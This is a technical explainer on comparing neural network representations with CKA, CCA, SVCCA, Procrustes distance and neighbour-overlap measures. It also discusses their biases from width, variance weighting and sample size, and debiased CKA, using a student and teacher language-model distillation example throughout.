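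CKA's weighting by variance is a flaw if variance doesn't reflect importance. In favour of the weighting, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction carries information that is consistent across networks.

But scale can also be arbitrary. In the stretched example, we could divide the next layer's weights on a by 10 in both networks. Both would then compute exactly what they did before the stretch, even though the stretch raised their CKA from 0.5 to 0.9999. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied this kind of rescaling to pretrained image classifiers and compared their activations before and after. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value fully reflected that the network's function was unchanged.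 A high CKA is therefore good evidence that two layers share their largest directions, but weak evidence about the rest.

### Where the measure came from

Dividing the numerator of CKA by $(N-1)^2$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Neuroscientists had their own method of comparing similarity tables, representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes centering.

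Simon Kornblith and three co-authors introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks in their 2019 paper, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They recommended it based on a test with a known answer. They trained ten small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they searched another network for the most similar layer, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position.

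Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer from the other, was right 45.4% of the time, and the best version of SVCCA, which correlates the main directions of two layers, was right only 15.1% of the time.

The result is less impressive for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. This time every measure did reasonably well at most of the points where they read the activations. But after the residual connection, where a layer's output is added to its input, linear CKA found the right layer 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a score based on canonical correlation. Studies that read the outputs of whole blocks, as Fang and colleagues did for the running example, measure at a similar point, so the 99.3%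 doesn't reliably indicate how accurate CKA will be there.

The test also checks only whether the highest score falls on the right layer. It doesn't measure how similar two layers with a CKA of 0.8 are, and it can't be used when a student has fewer layers than its teacher, because the right layer matches aren't known.

The next development was a way to compute CKA on large networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, could not easily hold the activations of every layer for a whole dataset in memory, so they worked in minibatches of 256 examples. For each minibatch they computed HSIC between the two layers and between each layer and itself. They averaged each of these over all minibatches and only then divided:

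$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,X)}\;\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{HSIC}}(Y,Y)}}$$

The bars stand for averages over minibatches. The researchers went through the test set ten times and used an unbiased estimate of HSIC, because the plain estimate would have made the score depend on minibatch size.

A simpler solution often works for language models. Each entry of $X^{\top}Y$ is a sum over tokens, so a program can add up the products one batch at a time, keep a running total of each column for the centering, and discard the activations. This gives the plain linear CKA of the full dataset exactly, and it is practical when the layers have a few thousand units. Layers of an image network can have far more units if each image position counts separately, and then the minibatch version is more useful.

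### Linear and Gaussian kernels

The "kernel" in CKA is the rule for measuring the similarity of two inputs. The dot product is the linear kernel. The main alternative is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs in each layer, so that multiplying a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change the score. With a small bandwidth, all distant pairs have a similarity close to 0, and the score mostly reflects which inputs are near neighbours.

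| Bandwidth, as a fraction of the median distance | Similarity of two inputs at half the median distance | Similarity at the median distance | Layers correctly matched in the convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.000004 | 80.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 99.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 99.3% |

As the bandwidth grows, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA. When the exponent is small, the kernel is approximately 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centering removes the 1 and turns the table of squared distances into a multiple of the table of centered dot products. Alvarez bounds the remaining gap by a quantity that shrinks with $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, where $\rho$ is the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth in units of the median distance. A single extreme token makes $\rho$ large. In language models with a few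 very large activations, Gaussian and linear CKA could therefore differ at bandwidths where they would agree on data without such outliers.

Researchers almost always use the linear kernel, as Bhattarai and colleagues note. A Gaussian kernel is worth adding when the question is about close neighbours. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that Gaussian results at bandwidth 0.4 were close to the linear ones, while those at 0.2 differed much more, so it used 0.2 to measure local structure.

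Changing the kernel doesn't remove the weighting by variance. In the stretched four-input example, inputs 1 and 3 are 20 apart in the student and 20.1 apart in the teacher, while inputs 1 and 4 are 20.1 apart in the student and 20 apart in the teacher. Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 is still above 0.999.

### Reading a heatmap

A heatmap shows the CKA of every pair of layers as a grid of colours. In the running example, the grid is 28 by 28, with the student's layers on one axis and the teacher's on the other. Drawing a heatmap of each model against itself also helps, because some patterns come from a single network rather than from the comparison. The diagonal is always 1 when a model is compared with itself, but it need not be when two models are compared.

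A bright band from the first layers to the last means that the networks pass through similar representations in the same order. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers appeared to fit between the shallower network's layers. If the same happened in distillation, a student and teacher of different depths would produce a slanted band.

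A checkerboard pattern in a CKA heatmap usually comes from the architecture. In residual networks, activations taken after a residual connection resemble each other more than they resemble activations inside the blocks. Taking activations at the same point in every block avoids this pattern.

A large bright square means that many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation according to CKA. Nguyen and colleagues found such squares in image networks that were very wide or very deep for the amount of training data. Squares also appeared in narrower networks when they were trained on less data. In the layers that formed a square, the first principal component explained most of the variance and stayed almost the same from layer to layer. When the researchers removed this component from the activations, the square nearly vanished. The high similarity therefore came from one dominant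 direction, and the other directions could have changed between layers.

The representations inside the squares were also specific to each network, even though layers outside them were often similar across networks. A dark region between a student and a teacher could therefore simply mean that their dominant directions differ. Recomputing the heatmap without the first principal component is a quick way to check this.

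A bright square can also indicate layers that contribute little. In one very deep image network, Kornblith and colleagues found that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

The colours need a fixed scale because many plotting programs assign the darkest colour to the lowest score in the grid and the brightest to the highest. A grid whose scores all lie between 0.95 and 0.99 then looks as varied as one whose scores run from 0 to 1, and two grids drawn this way can't be compared by eye.

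### Why no fixed value counts as similar

We can't conclude that two layers are similar just because their CKA is above a fixed threshold such as 0.9. In the four-input example, the same half-shared features scored anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9999, depending on the size of a.

Cloos and colleagues looked for a threshold using real brain recordings from monkeys and found none. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to make it more similar to the recordings. Along the way, they tested how well a simple decoder could recover details of the monkeys' task, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion, from the adjusted data. For one dataset, the score at which the adjusted data carried most of this information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across the six similarity measures they used. For another, adjusted data with a CKA close to 1 still carried less of this information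 than the recordings did. Because the data were built to score well, these results show that data can have a high CKA while lacking some of the task information, but not how often this would happen with a trained student.

Preprocessing can also move a score across a threshold. After Fang and colleagues silenced the most active units, a rule that classified layers as similar if they scored above 0.4 would have classified their lowest-scoring layers differently, although neither model had changed.

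## SVCCA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions with the largest variance, whereas canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, counts every direction equally. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), Procrustes distance and linear regression fall between the two. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only which inputs each layer places close together. The choice of measure matters because the same two layers can score near 1 on one measure and near 0 on another.

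### Canonical correlation analysis

If we give each unit in a layer a weight and add up the weighted activations, we get one number per input, which is a pattern like a, b or c in the four-input example. CCA matches such patterns across two layers:

1. Choose weights for the student's units and for the teacher's units so that the two resulting patterns correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is $\rho_1$.
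2. Find the next-best pair, using only patterns that are uncorrelated with those already taken from the same layer. This gives $\rho_2$.
3. Continue until the narrower layer has no directions left. In the running example, this produces 1536 correlations.

With $p_1$ as the smaller width, the two usual summaries are the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i^2 .$$

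Some statistical packages report only the sum of the squares, under the name Pillai's trace, so the user has to divide it by $p_1$.

CCA can find agreement that comparing single units misses. If the teacher's units carry a and b, and the student's carry a + b and a − b, no student unit has an absolute correlation above 0.71 with any teacher unit. But a and b are weighted sums of the student's units, so both canonical correlations are 1.

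When the student has a and b and the teacher has a and c, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Making a ten times larger in both networks raised CKA to 0.9999 but left the mean CCA at 0.5. The disadvantage is that mean CCA counts a direction containing only noise as much as one the network relies on for its answers.

### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with noisy directions by removing the small ones before running CCA. The method has three steps:

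1. Split each layer into its singular directions (its principal components, if the columns are centered) and keep the largest ones until they hold 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the correlations.

To support the first step, Raghu and colleagues trained two image networks from different starting weights and used SVCCA to find the directions they shared. When they restricted a 512-unit layer to its first 25 SVCCA directions, without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 units.

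However, truncation can discard the difference we want to measure. In the stretched example, a holds 100/101 of each layer's variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA keeps a and drops b and c. The only remaining correlation is 1, which gives a score of 1.0. If a were stretched by a factor of 9.9 instead of 10, it would hold 98.99% of the variance. SVCCA would then keep both directions in each layer, and the score would fall to 0.5.

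The score of 1.0 also depends on dividing by the number of directions kept, as Kornblith and colleagues do. Raghu and colleagues describe the divisor as the size of the smaller layer. If that means the layer's original two units, the score would be 0.5.

In language models with extreme activations, SVCCA can reduce a whole layer to a single direction if one unit holds more than 99% of the layer's variance. Researchers who use SVCCA should report how many directions they kept in each layer and repeat the calculation at other variance cutoffs.

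### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cutoff with a weighted mean of the canonical correlations. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many of the correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise, and that an unweighted mean therefore underestimates similarity.

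Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight based on how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert h_i\cdot x_j\rvert .$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical pattern, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the pattern of the layer's $j$-th unit. In the stretched example, the weights are 20 for a and 2 for b, so the score is 20/22, or 0.91.

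Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 data points, in which some directions were shared and the rest were smaller, independent noise. As they reduced the number of shared directions, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and the weighted mean remained largely stable.

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. If a is ten times larger in the student but not in the teacher, PWCCA is 0.91 with the student's weights and 0.5 with the teacher's. Rotating a layer can also change the score, because the weights depend on individual units.

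### Saturation and chance level

All CCA scores need many inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps can't tell layers apart once their width reaches the number of inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two activation matrices with $n$ rows and $p\ge n$ columns, and suppose that the rows of each are linearly independent. The proof works as follows:

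1. Add $p-n$ rows to $X$ to make an invertible square matrix $X'$, and do the same with $Y$ to make $Y'$.
2. Let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $X'A=Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation are $XA=Y$.
3. A measure $s$ that ignores invertible maps must therefore give $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for any other layer $Z$.

For CCA, that shared score is 1. Centering removes one dimension, so in the running example the 7B model's layer alone guarantees a perfect score with 3,585 tokens or fewer. With 5,000 tokens, the two layers have $1536+3584=5120$ directions in a space of 4,999 dimensions. They must share at least 121 dimensions, so at least 121 canonical correlations are exactly 1.

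Even when there are more inputs than units, unrelated layers don't score zero. After centering, patterns over $n$ inputs lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. Suppose that the wider layer has $p_2$ units and spans $p_2$ of these dimensions. Take any pattern of length 1 from the narrower layer. If nothing connects the two layers, each of the $n-1$ dimensions contains an equal share of its squared length on average. The expected share inside the wider layer is therefore $p_2/(n-1)$. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation is the average of these shares over the narrower layer's directions, so its chance level is

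$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}\right]=\frac{p_2}{n-1}.$$

For a width of 3584 and 10,000 inputs, this is $3584/9999\approx0.36$. The narrower layer's width doesn't appear in the formula. The chance level of the unsquared mean is at least as high, because a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square.

With the 24,568 tokens that Fang and colleagues used, the chance level would be 0.15 for a 7B teacher and 0.06 for a 1.5B teacher, so the wider teacher would look more similar to the student even if neither teacher had any connection to it. Lowering the 7B chance level to 0.05 takes about 72,000 independent inputs, which in practice means more than 72,000 tokens. In SVCCA, the chance level depends on the number of directions kept instead of the width, so it is usually lower. Shuffling the rows gives an estimate of the chance level for a particular dataset.

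Because CCA divides by the smaller width, a narrow student can score 1 without representing everything the teacher does. If the student has a and b, and the teacher has a, b and c, both canonical correlations are 1, and so is the score. Unlike a CKA score, it stays at 1 however large c becomes. In the running example, the 1.5B model could score 1 even if 2048 of the teacher's directions had no counterpart in it. A CCA score of 1 is still evidence that the student represents nothing the teacher lacks.

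### Why CKA replaced CCA

Gröger and colleagues describe CKA as a dominant tool for comparing deep networks. It doesn't saturate the way CCA does, and it needs no matrix decomposition. It did far better in the layer-matching test on small convolutional networks, where accuracy was 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. Kornblith and colleagues tried SVCCA with a range of cutoffs, and none revealed the order of the layers.

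The case for CKA is weaker for Transformers, where both CCA and PWCCA beat linear CKA after the residual connection. PWCCA found the right layer 87.0% of the time. The comparison used 75,804 tokens, so sample size was less of a problem. For language models, then, the main reason to prefer CKA is that it needs less data, and a CCA score is a useful second measurement when there are enough tokens.

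CCA misses differences in scale because rescaling units doesn't change canonical correlations. In the same Transformers, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern after the operation that rescales each unit, which CCA could not show.

### Procrustes distance

To compute Procrustes distance, we rotate one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measure the remaining gap:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F .$$

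There is an exact solution, so no training is needed. If $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, then

$$d^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

In the four-input example, $d^2=8+8-2\times4=8$. After we stretch a, $d^2=404+404-2\times400=8$. The rotation aligns a perfectly in both cases, and the mismatch between b and c stays the same size.

Raw distances depend on the size of the activations, so comparing several pairs of models requires dividing each centered matrix by its norm. The distance then runs from 0 for layers with the same geometry to 1.41 for layers with nothing in common. On this scale, stretching *a* does make the layers look closer, reducing the distance from 1 to 0.14.

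Small directions affect Procrustes distance more than CKA, because CKA adds up the squares of the singular values while Procrustes distance uses the values themselves. The two layers that shared one large direction and differed in fifty small ones have a CKA of 0.98, but their normalised Procrustes distance is 1, far from the 0 of a perfect match, and their mean CCA is 1/51, or about 0.02.

The basic definition requires equal widths. We could pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros, which would mean adding 2048 columns to the 1.5B model's matrix. Padding made no sense when we were subtracting unit 17 from unit 17, but it works here because the rotation can turn the student's directions toward any direction in the teacher's space. The zeros don't change any term in the formula for $d^2$, so we can apply the formula to the original matrices without padding. Bhattarai and colleagues use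 this form for teachers and students of different widths.

With padding, everything the teacher has and the student lacks adds to the distance. If the student has a and b and the teacher has a, b and c, then $d^2=8+12-16=4$, all of which comes from c.

The alternative to padding is to project the teacher onto as many principal components as the student has units. This removes the penalty for extra directions, but it can also remove directions the two networks share, so padding is the safer default. For example, if c is ten times larger than a and b, a projection onto two components keeps c and loses one of the student's two patterns.

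Bhattarai and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance is zero exactly when both layers have the same table of dot products between inputs. They also trained students to minimise this distance and report gains of up to 2 percentage points over other forms of hidden-state matching. For a student trained this way, a small distance mostly shows that the training worked, so an independent check needs a different measure.

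### Linear regression in both directions

Linear regression measures the share of variance in one layer, $R^2$, that we can predict from the other. Predicting the teacher from the student measures how much of the teacher's representation is linearly available in the student, which is also what the FitNets regressor requires. Predicting the student from the teacher shows whether the student has anything that we can't linearly predict from the teacher.

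If the student has features a and b and the teacher has a, b and c, the teacher predicts the student perfectly, but the student explains only two thirds of the teacher's variance. Comparing the two directions shows which network has more features, which a single symmetric score can't do.

Width alone can also produce such a difference. By the same argument as for CCA, an unrelated layer with $p$ units explains $p/(n-1)$ of the variance by chance. With 10,000 inputs, the 7B model would explain 36% of the 1.5B model's variance by chance, and the 1.5B model would explain 15% of the 7B model's. Computing $R^2$ on texts that were not used to fit the regression corrects for this, because a map fitted to chance patterns has no advantage on new texts.

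Two layers can predict each other perfectly by linear regression and still have different geometry. Suppose the student's layer has activations a and b, and the teacher's has 10a and b. Each layer predicts the other perfectly, but inputs 1 and 3 are 2 apart in the student and 20 apart in the teacher. Bhattarai and colleagues prove that, in general, a perfect linear fit from student to teacher preserves geometry only if the fitted map preserves lengths and angles.

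*Contravariance Theory* gives a reason why the choice between loose and strict measures may matter less on hard tasks. It proves that if a linear map plus a constant offset turns one network's activations into another's at two adjacent layers, then under certain conditions the individual units that the task uses must match one to one, apart from scale. The guaranteed share of matching units is the number the task requires divided by the layer's width. If a task required 300 units in a layer of 1536, the guarantee would cover only 20% of the layer. Teachers often have spare capacity, which is one reason to distil them, so the theorem may cover few of their units.

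Kornblith and colleagues also show how CCA, regression and CKA are related. All three add up the squared overlaps between the student's and teacher's principal components, but they weight them differently. With $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ as the variances of the components, the general weight is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa_X}\cdot\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa_Y}.$$

If $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ are both zero, every weight is 1, and the result is CCA. If both are very large, the weights become proportional to $\lambda_i\mu_j$, as in CKA. If $\kappa_X$ is very large and $\kappa_Y$ is zero, the result is the regression that predicts the student from the teacher. Each version needs its own normalisation. Kornblith and colleagues advise against intermediate values for exploratory work, because choosing the constants takes a lot of computation and makes the score harder to interpret.

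### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the size of distances and only uses their order. For each input $i$, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in the student, $N_X(i)$, and in the teacher, $N_Y(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, because each neighbour in one list has that probability of appearing in an unrelated list. Network width doesn't affect it, which makes the measure attractive for comparing a narrow student with a wide teacher. With $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 10{,}000$ inputs, the chance level is about 0.001, compared with 0.36 for mean squared CCA in the running example.

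The score depends on $k$. In the stretched example, each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks (for input 1, it is input 2), so the overlap at $k=1$ is 1.0. The second-nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 3 in the student and input 4 in the teacher. At $k=2$ the overlap is 0.5, below the chance level of 0.67.

Pattern a determines the nearest neighbour here because only two inputs lie on each side of it. With a thousand inputs on each side, the smaller patterns would determine which inputs were closest, and the overlap could reveal differences that barely affect CKA.

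Neighbour overlap can miss large-scale differences. Suppose two image networks both group cats with cats, dogs with dogs and trucks with trucks, but one places the dogs beside the cats and the other places them beside the trucks. If each image has the same nearest neighbours within its group in both networks, the overlap is 1.0 despite the different arrangement. In language models, a token's nearest neighbours may be other occurrences of the same word or other tokens from the same text. Excluding neighbours from the same text makes the test more demanding.

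Information imbalance, a related measure described in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026), gives a separate score for each direction of comparison between two networks. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in one network and finds that neighbour's rank in the other. It then averages these ranks and scales the result so that 0 means close agreement and 1 means no relation. For example, a teacher might separate dog breeds while its student only groups dogs together. The teacher's nearest neighbours would still be fairly close in the student, but the student's nearest neighbours might be far apart in the teacher.

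Umar and Laio avoid CKA and SVCCA because the representations they study may be strongly curved, and a linear correspondence describes curved representations poorly. Neighbour-based measures can detect similarity between two such representations even when no single linear map connects them.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it ignores | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling; in practice, most differences in small directions | For a first comparison of many layers, or when inputs are limited |
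| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map, and the wider layer's extra directions | When the scale of directions is irrelevant and inputs far outnumber the wider layer's units |
| SVCCA | Directions below the cutoff, and stretching that doesn't change which directions are kept | When small directions are known to be noise and the result holds at several cutoffs |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Much of the disagreement in directions that contribute little to the layer supplying the weights | When one layer is the natural reference and a hard cutoff would be arbitrary |
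| Procrustes distance | Rotation, and uniform scaling if each matrix is normalised first | When smaller directions should count and the arrangement of inputs matters |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the layer used for prediction | When the question is whether one network contains what the other represents |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Exact distances, and the arrangement of inputs beyond the nearest $k$ | When widths differ greatly, representations may be curved, or local structure matters most |

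## Correcting for differences in width, depth and sample size

Two unrelated layers can get a high CKA if they have many units and we compare them on few inputs. When we compare one student with several teachers on the same inputs, the widest teacher may therefore look the most similar just because it is wide. Reporting only the best match among many layers raises scores further, especially for deep networks, which have more layers to choose from.

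### How width raises CKA

Take a student layer with $d_1$ units and a teacher layer with $d_2$, and suppose that all the units vary independently with variance 1. Gröger and colleagues prove that, over $n$ inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{(n-1)^2}\right]=\frac{d_1d_2}{n-1}.$$

Up to a constant, this is the numerator of CKA. The true covariance of any student unit with any teacher unit is zero, but the covariance in a finite sample is usually slightly positive or negative, and its square averages $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up the squares of all $d_1d_2$ covariances, so these sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

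To get the null baseline of CKA itself, we also need the denominator. The student's own covariance matrix has $d_1$ diagonal entries close to 1 and about $d_1^2$ other entries whose squares average about $1/n$. Its squared entries therefore add up to roughly $d_1+d_1^2/n$, or $d_1(n+d_1)/n$, and the same holds for the teacher. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{null}}\approx\frac{d_1d_2/n}{\sqrt{d_1(n+d_1)/n}\,\sqrt{d_2(n+d_2)/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{d_1d_2}{(n+d_1)(n+d_2)}}.$$

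*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites an almost identical formula from 2008, with $n+1$ in place of $n$.

The formula gives the following baselines for the widths in the running example. They are calculated for layers with independent units, not measured on the two models.

| Number of inputs | 1.5B student and an unrelated 1.5B teacher | 1.5B student and an unrelated 7B teacher |
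|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 24,568 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.023 |

Suppose the 7B layer contained all 1536 directions of the 1.5B layer plus 2048 others, all with equal variance. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be $\sqrt{1536/3584}\approx0.65$. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of these widths would score higher.

Width also inflates the score of layers that are similar. Gröger and colleagues show that when two layers of equal width share part of their signal and the number of inputs $n$ is fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the width $d$ grows, whatever the true similarity. By the same reasoning as above, a true CKA of $c$ gives a score of about $(cn+d)/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, two layers with a true CKA of 0.25 would score 0.70 if their width were 1536 and 0.84 if it were 3584.

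### Why real activations have a lower baseline

The units of a trained network are far from independent, and a few directions usually hold much of the variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

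where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th principal component. If all $d$ components have equal variance, $\gamma=d$. If one component holds 50% of the variance and fifty others hold 1% each, $\gamma$ is only 3.9.

Repeating the derivation with unequal variances gives the same formula for the baseline, but with the participation ratios $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ in place of the widths. If the two layers in the running example had participation ratios of 50 and 100, the baseline with 1,000 inputs would be about 0.07 instead of 0.69. The width formula therefore works better as a rough upper bound than as an estimate.

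The width effect still appears in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared pretrained image models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose models differ mainly in width. They used the same 1,024 images for every pair and estimated each pair's chance threshold by shuffling. The threshold rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

The participation ratio $\gamma$ also affects how to interpret CKA scores after removing extreme units. If one unit supplies 99.8% of a layer's variance, $\gamma$ is barely above 1 and the null baseline is almost zero. Silencing that unit raises $\gamma$ and therefore the baseline, so part of any increase in CKA could be chance agreement. Fang and colleagues saw their lowest scores rise by about 0.3 after silencing the most active units. If their tokens were independent, the baseline could account for at most about 0.09 of that rise. However,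 tokens from one prompt resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller and the baseline could be higher. We could estimate this higher baseline by shuffling whole prompts.

### Random numbers and shuffled brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, although the matrices were unrelated. The formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. CKA would approach 1 only if both matrices became wider.

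They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the brain's blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks its magnetic fields. They ran each comparison with the real recordings in the right order, with the same recordings but the pictures shuffled, and with random numbers of the same shape.

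Plain CKA was high for random numbers. For MEG data, it was the same whether or not the researchers had shuffled the pictures, and for fMRI data it was only slightly higher when the pictures were in the correct order. A debiased version of CKA gave zero for the random and shuffled data and a small positive score for the correctly ordered fMRI data. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas of the brain best match the lower layers of a network and later areas the upper layers. It showed no similarity between the networks and the MEG data.

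Shuffled recordings scored lower than random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest this is because plain CKA responds partly to the typical structure of brain data. A simpler explanation is the difference in participation ratio. Real recordings have a low $\gamma$ because their columns are correlated. Shuffling the rows of a matrix leaves its principal components, and hence $\gamma$, unchanged, so shuffled recordings also have a low $\gamma$, while independent random numbers have a high one. This would also explain why the scores did not change when Murphy and colleagues gave each random column the mean and spread of the real one, since the columns were still independent.

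### Debiased CKA

The extra agreement comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is always positive. In a layer with $d$ independent units of variance 1, the diagonal entries are around $d$, while the entries for two different inputs have a typical size of only $\sqrt d$ and a random sign. The diagonals of any two tables therefore match, even if the layers have nothing else in common.

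Debiased CKA removes them. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two tables before centering, with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Le Song and four co-authors derived an unbiased estimate of HSIC, the quantity in the numerator of CKA:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right].$$

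The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two handle centering while keeping the diagonals excluded. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and for both self-comparisons in the denominator.

In the four-input example, the student has features a and b, the teacher has a and c, and plain CKA is 0.5. Without the diagonals, no position is nonzero in both tables, so the first term is 0. The full formula gives $-1.33$ for the student with the teacher and $2.67$ for each layer with itself, so debiased CKA is $-1.33/2.67 = -0.5$.

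A negative score makes sense here if we treat the four inputs as a small sample from many. Centered patterns over four inputs span only three dimensions, so two layers with two features each must share at least one direction. The lowest possible plain score for two such layers is 0.5, and randomly chosen ones would average 0.67. The correction is usually much smaller for larger samples.

We can compute the correction without storing the tables. The first term equals $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2$ minus the sum, over inputs, of the squared length of the student's activation vector times the squared length of the teacher's, and we can compute both parts in batches. Nguyen and colleagues used this estimator for their minibatches of 256 examples. With only 256 rows, two unrelated layers with the widths of the running example could score as high as 0.89 on plain CKA.

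Debiased CKA ranges from $-1$ to 1 and can fluctuate a lot when there are few inputs. Each HSIC estimate is unbiased, but combining them through division and square roots reintroduces some bias. The derivation also assumes independent inputs. Two tokens from the same text may be close together in both networks because they share a topic, and removing the diagonal doesn't remove this similarity from the score. Debiasing also doesn't change how CKA weights directions by their variance, so one shared direction with high variance can still hide many small differences.

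### When researchers record only some of the units

Having too few units in the sample has the opposite effect: it lowers debiased CKA. This is a common problem in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues show that if researchers record $Q_a$ units from one population and $Q_b$ from another, they should expect approximately

$$\text{true CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}.$$

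The approximation assumes that every unit has the same variance and that the HSIC estimates are precise. If both populations have 300 effective dimensions and researchers record 200 units from each, the factor is 0.40, so two perfectly aligned populations would score only 0.40.

The cause is similar to that of the width effect, but with units instead of inputs. The denominator of CKA compares each layer with itself, so it also pairs every unit with itself, which adds a positive amount. The numerator pairs student units only with teacher units, so it has no such term. This makes the denominator too large and the score too small. Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the products of a unit with itself. Their CKA estimate is still slightly biased because it is a ratio, but averaging the HSIC estimates from several independent trials before dividing reduces this bias.

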